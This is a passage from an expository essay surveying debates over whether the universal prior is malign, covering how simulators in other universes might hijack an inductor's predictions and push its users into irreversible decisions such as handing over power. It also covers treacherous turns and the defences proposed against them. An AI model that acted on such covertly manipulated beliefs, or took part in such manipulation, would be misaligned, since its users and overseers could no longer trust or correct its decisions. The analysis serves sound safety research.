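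Charlie Steiner, one of the contributors listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, attempted such a comparison in August 2022. He had expected it to show that the prior was fairly safe, but changed his mind. Suppose that someone in our universe finds a device that actually computes the prior. The intended model has to describe our universe and then pick out that person from all similar observers in it. Simulators also have to pick out our universe, but then only have to find the person among the observers who use the device. This saves them nearly all the bits that the intended model uses to find the person if there is only one user, but none if everyone uses the device, and they still need bits to specify their own universe.

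Using Christiano's figures, if simulators start with a weight of one in a million and both sides need the same number of bits to specify our universe, the simulators lead only when fewer than one in a million similar observers use the prior for important decisions. If a tenth of them did, the simulators would be about 17 bits behind. Steiner allows an exception for someone who stands out, such as the first person in a universe to find the device and make a momentous decision with it. That person is easy to specify no matter how many others follow, and is in even greater danger if they have never heard the argument and will predictably trust the answer. Since nobody has such a device, Steiner regards the result as mostly a curiosity.

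Widespread abstention from using the prior therefore leaves simulators with less to gain in total, so fewer of them should try to influence it. But those who do try have more weight with each remaining user, because they divide it among fewer users. Someone who returned to the prior because everyone else had given it up would be relying entirely on fewer simulators trying.

### Refusing to be influenced

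A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes that a user might make a poor target by refusing to do what simulators want. Simulators will invade the prior only if they expect the user to act on the resulting predictions, so a user who would never do so gives them no reason to try. People who never pay ransom are likewise poor targets for kidnappers.

Another commenter objected that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can decide anything, and that these beliefs come from the prior. Simulators do not look like simulators to the agent: "They're just beliefs about the way the world is." Any suspicion the agent had about its beliefs would be one more belief from the same source. The first commenter sketched a probabilistic reply. Simulators would copy the agent's observations only if they expected to gain influence, so an agent whose reasoning takes no account of such copies can assign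 zero probability to being one. The objector could not see how an agent could ignore its own model of the world. If the model began to predict that nearly every available action would end terribly, without representing any simulators, the agent would have nothing to refuse. The two did not reach agreement.

Both could be right about different kinds of user. A government that consults an inductor but has other ways to forecast can sensibly decide in advance to ignore the inductor's predictions, and simulators could foresee this. An AI whose beliefs all come from the prior has no other forecasts to fall back on. Kosoy's Cartesian AI is of this kind, which makes it a far better target for simulators than a cautious institution that uses an inductor.

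Some people expect causal decision theory to protect an agent, because an agent that considers only the effects its actions cause would make no deals with beings it cannot affect. A commenter under Wyeth's post calls this a misconception. Suppose such an agent learns that aliens will run trillions of simulations of it and reward the copies that obey. If it concludes that 99.9% of its copies are in these simulations, it should obey by its own standards, because it is probably one of those copies and obeying would cause the reward. The reply was that a trillion simulations do not have a trillion times the prior weight of one, and that the agent would learn from experience when the promised rewards failed to arrive. Threats might work for longer, since an agent that always obeys never finds out whether the punishment was real. The first commenter also pointed out that experience may come too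 late if the simulators ask for something irreversible, such as handing over power.

A more modest refusal is to act only when the leading hypotheses agree. In the discussion of Kosoy's review of Xu's essay, one participant suggested an AI that stops and asks a human supervisor whenever its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that an AI that stopped for every small conflict would never do anything. If it ignored conflicts below some margin, the simulators' hypotheses would win, because a Cartesian AI assigns them vastly higher probability. Another participant thought such thresholds could work only if the honest hypothesis was within about 30 bits of the simulators', a ratio of a billion to one. A 30-bit limit would be enough if Xu's 30 to 40 bits were most of the simulators' advantage and they used some of it to describe their own universe. It would not be enough if a simple output channel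 saved them a hundred bits, as Kosoy thinks it might.

Users can also choose which decisions to entrust to the inductor. One reviewer of Xu's essay argued that giving the inductor enough data before asking for a prediction would remove the simulators' influence in any computable world, though nobody can calculate how much is enough. A reply pointed out that simulators can wait for important decisions on which the user gets no feedback. Manipulation would not matter much if users relied on the inductor for important decisions only when they would learn the truth in time to recover from a mistake. This would deny simulators the irreversible decisions they most want.

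### Changing the prior

Users could change the prior so that simulators lose their advantage, instead of refusing to act on it. Jessica Taylor examines several ways to do this in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. Her example is an inductor that predicts what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, so that its owners can read the answer a year early.

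The obvious change is to let the inductor make the anthropic update itself, by giving more weight to the kinds of data that inductors like itself receive. This would remove the simulators' main advantage, but Taylor thinks they could still influence the inductor. Alien civilizations could build many inductors of the same kind, give them the data our inductor has received, and follow it with a message of their own choosing. If they guessed our data well, most inductors that had seen it would be theirs, and our inductor would predict their message. Learning to recognize simulations would not prevent this, because the aliens could use real planets, which Taylor calls zoos, and send tiny robots to alter what the person in the room writes.

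Another change would give more weight to inductors whose decisions affect a large part of the universe, since an inductor in a zoo has little influence outside it. This requires writing a formula for influence before the inductor has learned which parts of the universe matter. Aliens could exploit any mistake in the formula, for instance by giving their zoos control of a worthless region that it overvalues. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the formula right, and reports that Christiano was too.

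One commenter answered that an agent with the right goals would not need the formula. If its choices matter far more on the real Earth than in a zoo, it should act as though it were there, even if it probably is not. The difficulty then moves to the goals. If the agent learns them by watching a human teacher, simulators can distort its predictions about the teacher. Taylor agreed that the answer only moves the problem to another level.

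Taylor doubts that a speed prior would help either, because a program might reason briefly about zoos without simulating any aliens. A commenter asked how the program could know what message the aliens would send without simulating them, and the post does not resolve the question. Taylor reports that Christiano thinks neural networks without weight sharing are probably harmless. In such networks, each step of computation needs its own parameter, which severely penalizes long computations.

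Xu suggests randomizing the prior. Simulators gain 20 to 30 bits from the choice of machine only if they know which version of the prior a target uses. Users could make that choice depend on very precise historical data, so that simulators would have to reproduce the history exactly to learn which machine was chosen. If they could not, no civilization could concentrate on the targets whose machine favoured it. By Xu's figures, this would remove most of the advantage and leave the 10 bits that come from the rarity of important decisions.

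Xu notes two assumptions behind this. The first is that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true everywhere. Simulators with enough computing power might follow the history up to the draw and read off the result. If the draw depended on chance events, they might follow every outcome and send data only to the versions of the user whose draw favoured them. The second is that simulators in different universes cannot coordinate. If they could, civilizations that did well under different machines might agree to cover one another's targets.

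If the defence worked, it would make the inductor only slightly less accurate. If every machine in the draw could simulate every other with at most 30 extra bits of program, the limit on the inductor's total prediction error would rise by at most 30 ln 2, or about 21 confident mistakes.

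## Acting without knowing which act has an effect

Simulators have something to gain if a user trusts the inductor, but they still have to change a prediction. Cohen argues that they could never work out how, because nothing inside their world shows which of its features the program turns into output. They would therefore have no reason to prefer one act to another, and sensible simulators would not bother.

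### The tape that simulators cannot see

Cohen makes the argument with a Turing machine that has three kinds of tape. It can only read its input tape, which holds random bits. It can read and rewrite its work tapes, moving in either direction, and it can only write on its output tape, without going back. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of internal states, and a table of instructions determines its next step from that state and the symbols it is reading. Cohen's version of the universal prior gives less weight to machines with more states and equal weight to machines with the same number of states.

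Simulators live on a machine's work tapes. They and everything around them are patterns of symbols there, and they can learn by experiment the rules by which those patterns change. The inductor uses only what the machine writes on its output tape. Since the machine never reads that tape, nothing on it can affect the work tapes, so two machines that differ only in their output instructions contain the same world. The inhabitants could not learn by experiment which of the two they live in. Even if a work tape happened to hold an exact copy of the output, they could not find out that it did.

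Cohen's example is a machine with ten states, two work tapes and an input tape, all using only the symbols 0 and 1. The table needs an output instruction for each of the 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 combinations of state and symbols, and each instruction can be to write 0 and move on, write 1 and move on, or do nothing. That makes 3^80 sets of output instructions, about 10^38, all equally likely and consistent with everything the simulators have seen. The simulators therefore have a maximum-entropy belief about the output, one that spreads probability evenly over every possibility. A guess at the full set would succeed once in about 10^38 attempts, a penalty of 127 bits, and greater intelligence would not improve the odds.

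Even if the simulators discovered that state 7 organizes most of what happens in their world, they still would not know whether the machine writes anything while in state 7. Cohen thinks simulators who build a beacon, a conspicuous structure intended to end up in the output, would be wrongly assuming that a thing's importance inside their world has a bearing on the output instructions.

The options are also symmetrical, because for every set of output instructions there is an equally likely one with the 0s and 1s exchanged. Suppose simulators value a 1 as the next output bit at 100 and a 0 at nothing. Any act that leads one machine to write a 1 leads its counterpart to write a 0. If the machine writes another bit, every act is therefore worth 50 on average, including doing nothing. Christiano disagreed when Cohen asked him about this.

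### Sending a whole string

Christiano replies that simulators want an inductor to expect a 1 after seeing certain data, rather than after any data at all, so they send that data followed by a 1.

Suppose the camera has recorded 0101. The simulators send 01011 as a series of very high-energy photons, using one frequency for 0 and another for 1. Among the machines that read these photons, half the weight belongs to machines that print 01011, and the other half to machines that swap the symbols and print 10100. The camera's first bit was a 0, so the inductor discards the second half, and the remaining machines all predict a 1. The simulators lose half their weight, a penalty of one bit, because they don't know which frequency means 1. Christiano adds that the intended model has the same penalty, since it too has to specify which symbol stands for which reading.

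Christiano accepts that simulators could not raise the share of all sequences that begin with a 1, or change any other property that swapping 0s and 1s would reverse. But the data break this symmetry, because the simulators know which string they are trying to match.

Cohen agreed that this would work if the simulators knew what their machine had printed so far, but asked what would happen if they did not. Christiano answered that a vast number of programs compute the simulators' universe and differ only in how they extract bits from it, so the simulators have no single machine to worry about. Each act changes the output of all these programs at once. A tiny share of them output the string the simulators meant to send, and the act succeeds to the extent that this share has more weight than the intended model.

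Cohen replied that simulators could equally well ask which of those machines they are in, and work out how likely its output is to have a given property. If no act changes that probability, no act changes the prior. But Cohen conceded that if the simulators write a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere in their world, the string becomes more likely to appear in the output, because they expect the output to be simple relative to that world. Simple variations on the string, such as its mirror image, become more likely by almost as much. Cohen therefore withdrew the claim that the simulators' beliefs have maximum entropy, but still thought that they had learned very little and that their control would be extremely limited and imprecise.

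The figure of 3^80 also covers too few possibilities. Christiano pointed out that none of those sets of instructions makes the machine print what a camera sees. To read a recording off a hard drive, a program has to find the drive, follow it as its planet moves, and decode its magnetization, which takes many extra states. Cohen accepted that output rules can add states, and that some add fewer than others. Rules of different lengths do not have equal weight, and simulators who know their physics can calculate which ones are short. They therefore don't have to treat all rules alike, though they still cannot learn which one applies to them.

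### Which places programs read

Christiano's main argument is that simulators who try to write somewhere easy to read should do better than the people who built the camera, who also knew nothing about output rules and were not trying to write anywhere easy to read.

If the simulators' physics were the Game of Life, an old hard drive would be a huge, irregular arrangement of live cells drifting across the grid. The simulators could instead write to a single cell or to the spot where their universe began, which a much shorter program could read. The weights of all the places a program might read must have a finite sum, so they shrink towards zero for distant places, but a place that is easy to describe can have a large share of the total. Writing the same data in a quadrillion places might gain the simulators up to 50 bits under rules that pick a location more or less at random. Christiano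 also suggests arranging clumps of matter the size of stars, running experiments at energies that never occur naturally, and changing how matter is distributed when the universe breaks apart.

Some simple output rules are of no use to simulators. One rule mentioned in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* prints whether the number of live cells is odd or even. The rule is short, but changing any one cell reverses its output, so simulators would have to control or predict the entire grid. Christiano agrees that simulators can't influence the output of most rules, but thinks they can ignore these and influence many of the others at once.

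Christiano illustrates the comparison with invented numbers. In this example, a fraction 2^−1000 of all output rules read a particular camera, and a fraction 2^−600 read the highest-energy events in the universe, which simulators could arrange. Simulators would almost certainly be wrong about any given rule, but their channel would have 2^400 times the weight of the camera's. In Christiano's view, Cohen's argument from ignorance would show that the inductor is safe only if the camera were more likely to be read than the best channel simulators can control.

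Cohen objects that the simulators also have to find the camera, since only a small part of the mixture they send matches any one inductor's data. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) repeats this point while rejecting Christiano's argument and five others about AI trained to imitate people. Christiano's essay introduces simulators by noting how many bits it takes to specify where the data come from, as though simulators could avoid needing those bits. Cohen and Hutter call this a mistake, because simulators who sample a place at random are just as unlikely to hit the right one. They write that Christiano seemed to accept this earlier, but that they "struggled to get clarity" on it in more recent conversations.

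With a trillion targets, as in the earlier example, picking one adds 40 bits to the invented 600 for the channel. The total of 640 is still far below the camera's 1,000, so the simplest form of the objection does not save the intended model. Cohen and Hutter's main criticism is that a program could choose directly among the streams that feed important decisions, without simulators, and would therefore be simpler. That program also needs 40 bits to pick a target, but it doesn't need a channel. The criticism holds if describing "an important stream" takes fewer bits than the simulators and their channel together. Christiano finds it implausible that this description could be shorter than that of every channel simulators might control, such as "the highest-energy events" or "the sequence that appears most often". Cohen thinks the two are close, and has guessed that a channel simulators could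 both control and identify would take about 40 bits.

Cohen also doubts that simple regions are the right places to act. If simulators assume that their machine has a large share of the inductor's weight, they should conclude that it is probably one of the simplest machines that print those bits. The bits are then unlikely to come from a simple region, because a much simpler machine could have printed them. Simulators should expect the output to reflect the most complicated parts of their world, such as their society and its history. An eccentric minority could not influence those parts by setting up a transmitter in a remote place. It would have to change things that everyone else cares about, and the majority would not let it. Cohen's own best plan for influencing watchers would be to make the world go the way they should believe worlds go, for instance by trying to show that virtue pays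 and that nuclear waste is cheap to store.

This reasoning works for an undisturbed region. It is much weaker for a region where simulators have written a copy of somebody's camera data, because a simpler machine without simulators would not print that copy. The region can be simple to describe even if the data written there is complicated.

The objection about timing is harder to answer. Cohen expects most simple machines that produce life to start printing long before life appears. By the time anyone can write a message, the output contains ages of natural events and is unlikely to match what any camera records. Making a machine wait for intelligent life would take extra instructions to recognize it. Christiano's simulators therefore concentrate on rules that start printing after a long delay, or on a signal that never occurs without the simulators, such as an unprecedented collision of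 particles. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth credits the researcher Abram Demski with noticing that very late times may take too many bits to specify. Simple ways around this seem to require the program to include a definition of intelligence, and such a program could point directly to the inductor.

The description length that a delay adds depends on the number of steps. Step 10^100 has a short description, while an arbitrary step of about that size takes some 330 bits. Simulators who know their physics and starting conditions could count steps and be ready to write at the round numbers, so lateness alone need not defeat them. The intended model also has to specify when its camera starts recording. Christiano concedes that simulators have one real handicap, which is that they act late, in a world full of interesting things. The camera is early, when there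 are fewer other things that a rule like "find something interesting and read it" could pick out. Christiano expects this handicap to be tiny compared with the advantage simulators get from trying to be read.

### No feedback

In Christiano's illustrative story, the simulators build their channels and use them indefinitely without ever learning whether they work. If a program prints one wrong bit, it drops out of the inductor's calculation, but the people inside it notice nothing. They might go on transmitting for a billion years after their first mistake, unable to distinguish their failure from success or from a universe in which there was never an inductor.

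Simulators can still choose among channels before they start, because they can study mathematically how many bits an output rule needs and look at how other civilizations define their priors. But they cannot find out that they overlooked something, so they cannot improve by trial and error, which is how people usually get good at difficult projects. For this reason, Cohen and Hutter say that simulators must be not only intelligent but also "immune to concerns of futility, unverifiability, and expense".

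Cohen compares the simulators' position to a bandit problem, in which a player chooses between slot machines. One machine always pays 0.9. The other pays 1 or 0 with equal chance, so it is worth 0.5 on average, and a sensible player always chooses the first. A player who flipped a coin and, on heads, acted as if the second machine were certain to pay 1 would average only 0.7. This is Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a possibility at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. The strategy works when the player sees the results and learns from them. Simulators never see any results, so it would only lower their average payoff.

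In Cohen's view, Christiano's accounting relies on this kind of behaviour at several points. If there is one chance in a thousand that a certain channel is the real one, Christiano treats it as though one civilization in a thousand would act on it, which adds a 10-bit penalty. Cohen objects that people who think there is a 1% chance of snow do not put on snow boots one day in a hundred, and raises the same complaint about Christiano's suggestion that simulators could make the attempt with only 1% probability. If each step needs a few bits to override what a reasonable agent would do, the agents' goals explain very little, and the program might as well specify the behaviour directly.

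According to Cohen, such a program's instructions would have to give the inhabitants correct beliefs about the output that no evidence supports. Marking one location as special would not be enough, because the inhabitants might well treat it as sacred but would have no good reason to think anyone read it. The output would also have to depend on that location in just the way their superstition supposed. Christiano agrees that building in such beliefs would be impractical, but thinks it unnecessary, because simulators only have to make their best guesses.

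Christiano answers the charge of irrationality by arguing that simulators with something to gain will choose the best act available to them, which does at least as well as guessing at random. Simulators who understood their situation well would use the best set of channels. This addresses part of the bandit comparison, because a player can pull only one lever at a time, whereas simulators can write the same message in many places, and each copy has its effect in the programs that read it. They need only judge that the combined chance is worth the effort, even if no one channel is certain. That judgment depends on what else they could do with their resources, which the machine that pays 0.9 represents. The lack of feedback does not directly change this calculation, but it means they can estimate the chance only by reasoning.

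### Keeping the world running

Cohen allows that simulators can infer something about their output if they believe they exist because somebody is running a great many machines and keeping those whose output matches some stream of data. Their world is still running, so its output must have matched so far. They can also infer that the data come from a world with computers in it. Cohen doesn't think our own universe has an output tape, but people trying to influence an inductor would have to suppose that theirs did.

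These people would have a strong reason to change nothing. If their world made a wrong prediction, the inductor would stop running it, so a treacherous turn would kill them in exchange for a slight chance of altering someone else's universe. Cohen expects a plan to keep the simulation going to attract far more support than a plan to end it at a well-chosen moment, and thinks even people with no interest in the prior might join. They would also have no reason to imitate another world's data, because their output has been right so far, whatever it is, and the best policy is to carry on as before.

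Christiano's essay allows that some simulators would predict accurately forever. Cohen later guessed that of every 32 civilizations that tried to control their output, 31 would be trying to survive, which is a penalty of 5 bits for the treacherous turn. If those 31 imitated the same data as the manipulators, they would have the same lead over the intended model and would still predict honestly when the critical decision came. Manipulators would then control only about 3% of the simulators' weight, however large the lead was, even 30 or 40 bits.

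This protection depends on what the survivors imitate. Manipulators care only about important decisions, but people who want to survive have reason to target any inductor that might be running them. If one decision in a thousand is important, as Xu guesses, and the survivors spread their messages evenly over all decisions, their weight in an inductor used for an important decision falls a thousandfold. The manipulators would then have about 97% of the simulators' weight in that inductor.

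Christiano rejects the belief behind the survival motive, because nobody is running all these machines and nobody could. The argument is about what the universal prior contains, and it matters in practice for systems that reason about the prior in the abstract. The simulators are "being imagined or reasoned about", so a wrong prediction would not stop any running process. Christiano adds that the channels worth using have not yet printed anything. The simulators' existence is therefore no evidence that their output has matched any data, and worlds whose output matched somebody's data by accident should be much rarer. Cohen regards the difference between simulating and imagining a civilization as a side issue and does not answer Christiano's point.

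The reply weakens the survival motive, but it puts Christiano's simulators in the same position as those in Kosoy's and Matolcsi's versions, who have a motive only if they treat their choice as tied to a distant reasoner's estimate of them. Christiano's original essay does not discuss this, but the reply to Cohen does. If only a few civilizations reason this way, the simulators' weight falls accordingly, and Christiano says the whole argument breaks down if none do.

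Christiano also describes an intermediate case, in which a reasoner simulates only the early history of a civilization, or a few individuals or algorithms, to check whether they commit to influencing the prior. A commitment made inside that simulation causes the reasoner to expect manipulation, so even people who care only about what their acts cause have a reason to make one. Christiano thinks this may be the most robust version of the argument. The survival motive would give them little reason to commit, since the reasoner needs only the early history and would then stop the simulation, whatever they had promised.

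By the end of the exchange, Christiano thought the comparison between channels and cameras was very one-sided, and was mainly uncertain whether any advanced civilization would have the motive to influence an inductor. The answer might depend on the kind of inductor and how long it had to reason, because a hasty prediction might have no real connection to what the simulators decided.

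## Whether the return would justify the effort

Simulators who knew exactly how to change a distant prediction might still have better uses for their resources. An attempt makes sense to them only if

(chance that a target exists) × (chance that its users act on the prediction) × (chance that the simulators' message decides the prediction) × (value of deciding it) > (cost of the attempt)

Each chance is the probability that a condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. The simulators give up the value of whatever else they could have done with the same resources.

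The answer depends heavily on the last two terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three chances are 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, which multiply to one in a million. If an attempt takes a billionth of everything a civilization has, it is worthwhile as long as success is worth more than a thousandth of what it has. If success meant control of a second universe as valuable as the first, the expected value of the attempt would be a thousand times that of the resources used. If the attempt takes a thousandth of everything, success has to be worth more than a thousand such universes. Christiano assumes something like the first case. In the story written for Cohen, the civilization spends a billion billion years of work on the problem and still counts that as a tiny fraction of its energies.

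### What the search would cost

In 2018 X4vier doubted that the effort would be small. Simulators need more than the bits one camera will record. They first have to simulate all kinds of universes to find out which ones they care about, and where in those universes somebody uses an inductor to make a momentous decision. They may then have to simulate their own universe to choose output channels, though Cohen thinks they could never identify those channels. In return they get only a little influence over our beliefs, because simulators with opposed aims in other, similarly simple universes compete for it. X4vier thought there was a good chance the simulators would rather spend the computation on something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

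An enormous search doesn't reduce the weight of the simulators' program in the prior, but it uses computers they could use for other things. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* calls this the computational burden.

Christiano first answered that the simulations do not take much computation in total, because simulators can simulate a target's world once, collect the bits from its camera, and send them through as many channels as they like. This answer leaves out the computation needed for the search. When X4vier pressed the point, Christiano admitted to having considered only the work done while the messages are being sent, and said that the original essay does not argue for the rest, but still thought the job easy enough.

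Xu treats the search as requiring a roughly fixed amount of resources, which simulators can spread over many universes. In the invented example, a search that took a thousandth of a civilization's resources would return as much per unit of resources as the smaller attempt if it served a million equally valuable targets. But the simulators would have to divide their weight among those targets, which takes 20 bits off their lead in each. They would still be ahead if they started with a lead of 40 bits, but not with a lead of 10.

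The simulations may also need less detail than X4vier supposed. Matolcsi points out that a civilization probably makes many of its pivotal decisions before it leaves its own planet or the neighbouring stars. Simulating one planet for a while takes little computing compared with what a whole universe could supply afterwards. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a comment by Wei Dai, who adds that simulators can reduce the computing needed by stopping each simulation soon after intervening in it and using the same computers for a fresh copy of an undisturbed run.

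Xu expects civilizations with a great deal of computing power to find it relatively easy to predict how people in simpler universes use the prior. Christiano argues that it does not matter whether small universes can simulate us if we get the attention of inhabitants of very big ones, some of whom also care about small universes. Counting only the largest 1% of universes reduces the simulators' advantage by about 7 bits. Similarly, if 90% of civilizations found it too hard to work out a simple model of their own physics, the advantage would shrink by only about 3 bits. To defeat the argument this way, Christiano says, a critic would need many different obstacles that each stop 90% of civilizations. Wyeth does list a large supply of usable computing power among the things simulators would need for the argument to work.

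Christiano sees a harder problem than the search. An exact simulation of a target's history may predict its data much better than a rough one, but may take a great deal of computation. Suppose the intended model computes the real history and so predicts a stretch of data with certainty, while a rough simulation gives each correct bit a probability of 99%. The simulators then lose 0.0145 bits of weight per bit of data, which erases a 40-bit lead after about 2,800 bits. Xu expects a megabyte of data, or 8 million bits, behind an important decision. The calculation exaggerates the danger to simulators where the data depend on chance events, since the intended model has to guess those too.

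Christiano concedes that if exactness matters this much, the actual universal prior, conditioned on real data, could be benign. That would not protect an AI that only reasons about the prior. Such an AI cannot compute the exact history either, so it is no better than the simulators at telling whether their version is accurate. Christiano also doubts that the concession matters much, because the largest universes could have the resources to run exact simulations.

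### What simulators would want with our universe

A commenter on X4vier's post asked why simulators would spend any resources on influencing us. If they have enough computing power to simulate many universes like ours, what do they want our universe for? And if they want it, why would they bother to manipulate our AI systems, when they could run simulations of us until we concluded that we were probably in one?

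The second question is about a different method, close to the one Matolcsi later described, but simulators using it would still need to search and have a motive. The first question is harder, and the answer depends on what the simulators value. If they want happy copies of themselves, and value each additional copy equally, then they could gain as many copies from a second universe as it can hold. Simulating our universe would not give them room for more copies, because the simulation would run on computers they already own. X4vier's happy copies are therefore a reason not to search only if the resources used in the search could make more copies than the search is likely to gain.

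Other simulators might care about things that computing in their own universe cannot change, such as whether the inhabitants of another universe suffer. In Christiano's story, a civilization suspects that it owes its existence to somebody's universal prior and that this person's universe is more meaningful than its own. Such simulators would value influence there more than resources at home.

Xu considers a return that grows with success, because simulators who take over a universe can use it to influence the prior again and take over more. But weight falls exponentially with complexity, so each added universe may contribute little to their total. Xu thinks the effect might be quite strong or might amount to nothing.

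### Competition for the same targets

X4vier also objected that competition would leave each civilization with hardly any influence. Christiano replies that this concedes the argument. If few civilizations try, each attempt gains a lot, so more of them have a reason to try. If so many try that another attempt isn't worthwhile, then simulators already control the prior, and which ones do matters little to the user.

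Christiano expects new attempts to stop only when simulators have a large majority of the weight. How large depends on how profitable the first attempt would be. Suppose enough civilizations can join, each adds the same small weight, and together they have r times the weight of the intended model. A newcomer then gains 1/(1 + r) of what it would have gained with no rivals. Newcomers stop arriving when 1 + r equals the first attempt's gain divided by the resources it uses. If the first attempt would gain 1,000 times the resources it uses, simulators end up with 99.9% of the weight. If it would gain only twice what it uses, they end up with half. If it would gain less than it uses, nobody starts. X4vier ended the exchange by agreeing with Christiano, but Christiano's reply answers the objection about rivals only where the search uses few resources compared with the gain.

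Rival simulators might also cancel one another out. If equal numbers push a decision in opposite directions, each can foresee that the net effect will be close to zero and decide not to try. Xu doubts that the balance would be so even, because one simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior, and civilizations with different values will often care about different decisions.

Xu suggests that even if 100 equally influential universes wanted different things from the same decision, each could act with a 1% chance and expect a hundredth of the resources at stake. If they drew lots independently, there would be a 37% chance that none acted, a 37% chance that exactly one did, and a 26% chance that two or more collided. They would do better to divide the targets in advance, if they could agree how. The lottery also works only if each draw has a single outcome. If a universe contains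 real randomness, the prior includes every outcome in proportion to its probability, so all 100 rivals appear in it, each at a hundredth of its weight.

Xu thinks the civilizations would keep to such a scheme for the reasons that motivate functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were deciding for everyone who reasons as it does. Christiano expects them to go further by bargaining early in their history, agreeing to use their influence for some compromise between their values, and then together doing just enough to outweigh the intended model. He admits this is a minority view.

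Another commenter under X4vier's post asked whether anyone had shown that trade between universes could work, even in a toy model. Someone recalled a theorem by Critch about two programs that have limited computing time and can read each other's code. Such programs can often prove how the other will behave in much less time than it would take to run it. The commenter who had asked accepted that trade was possible given enough assumptions, but suspected that successful traders might be vastly outnumbered by programs mistakenly trading with partners who did not exist. Without bargains, competition raises the amount simulators spend and lowers what each gets in return.

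### Trying with a small probability

Simulators can reduce the expected effort of an attempt by committing to it with only a small probability. If a civilization tries with a probability of 1%, its expected effort falls by 99%. Its weight in the prior also falls to a hundredth, a loss of about 7 bits, which Christiano considers small. But the simulators' goal is control of the prediction, which may fall much less. If they outweigh the intended model by 1,000 to 1, they control 99.9% of the prediction. At a hundredth of the weight, they still outweigh it by 10 to 1 and control 90.9%.

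| Simulators' weight against the intended model | Share of the prediction if they always try | Share if they try 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 0.1% |

Cohen objected that randomizing reduces the benefit along with the effort. Someone who will not pay $100 for a pair of shoes could buy them with 1% probability, for an expected price of $1, but would get the shoes only one time in a hundred. Cohen could not see how choosing between two policies by coin flip could be worth more than following the better one.

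Christiano agreed that the weight falls in proportion to the effort, but denied that the value does. The prior gives a message weight proportional to the probability that simulators send it. The prediction is a ratio of weights, so it barely changes while the simulators' weight remains much larger than the competing weight. Tax audits work in a similar way. Auditing one return in a hundred produces far more than a hundredth of the honesty that auditing them all would, because taxpayers respond to the policy without knowing which returns the office will pick.

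Simulators can therefore gain by randomizing whether to try, even when a definite attempt would use more resources than the result is worth. Suppose that a definite attempt uses resources worth 100 times as much as full control of the prediction, and that the simulators' lead over the intended model is 1,000 to 1. If they try one time in 500, they still outweigh the intended model by 2 to 1 and control two-thirds of the prediction, and the resources they expect to use are worth a fifth as much as full control. In general, with a lead of L to 1, some probability of trying is worthwhile whenever a definite attempt uses resources worth less than L times as much as full control. As Christiano puts the challenge, a critic who accepts that simulators have a lead of 10 bits has to show that they would not try even if they had to act in only one world out of 1,000.

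The saving disappears when control falls in step with weight, as the last rows of the table show for simulators with a small lead or none. Christiano names two other cases. Rival simulators may be trying to influence the same prediction, so a civilization that cuts its own weight loses control to them, or a third model may have much more weight than the intended one.

The reply also assumes that the target's expectations depend on the policy, for instance because the target can reason about a commitment the civilization made early on. Such a commitment matters most when the attempt takes a lot of effort. A civilization selected at random to send the message has to make the full effort, which in the example above is 100 times what the prize is worth. It would rather back out, and a target that foresaw this would not expect a message.

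### Tiny chances of enormous gains

The condition for acting multiplies the chances of success by the value of the prize, so a large enough prize can justify an attempt however unlikely it is to succeed. Simulators might reject this reasoning.

The odds of success depend partly on how the simulators picture their position. With Christiano's invented figure of 2^−600 for the channel they control, simulators who see themselves in a single program, as Cohen describes them, have one chance in 2^600 of affecting anything. Simulators who see themselves in all the programs at once, as Christiano describes them, are certain to add a small weight to their message. If that weight is larger than the intended model's, the prediction almost certainly changes, and the remaining uncertainty is whether anyone uses the prior and acts on it. The weights are the same in both pictures, but only Cohen's simulators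 have to be willing to gamble on extremely long odds.

Philosophers call that taste fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any sure gain and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure gain. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research that has a minute chance of one day allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory, which ranks options by the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that this is very counterintuitive but argues that the alternatives are worse.

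*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to refuse a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that pays out with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years at 0.999 times that probability, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent because it multiplies the prize by 10 and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but pays out less than one time in 10^21.

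In a series of lottery tickets, each ticket could offer a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize than the one before. Anyone who wants to avoid preferring the last ticket to the first has to refuse one of the trades, or deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts the whole series of trades, and timid if it sometimes refuses a slightly lower probability however much the prize grows. Expected value theory is reckless exactly when there is no upper limit to how good a finite prize can be.

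Reckless simulators would have a motive to influence some inductor, but it might well not be ours. A few extra bits of program can make a universe vastly larger, so the payoff can grow faster than the chance of getting it shrinks, and a reckless civilization would keep turning to larger targets. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above a guaranteed finite one.

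Influencing inductors would also have to compete with other long shots. In the thought experiment *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, answer with "many muggers", modelled on the old objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods to bet on. A civilization that values long shots might similarly find a better one in undiscovered physics at home.

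A commenter under Matolcsi's post argued that agents who can be moved by such promises would not last, because anybody could ruin them with a large enough promise or threat. The comment was about AI systems, but it would also apply to simulators, who need to survive for a very long time. However, it shows only that simulators must refuse promises and threats from strangers, and they could still spend a small part of their wealth on a gamble they had worked out for themselves.

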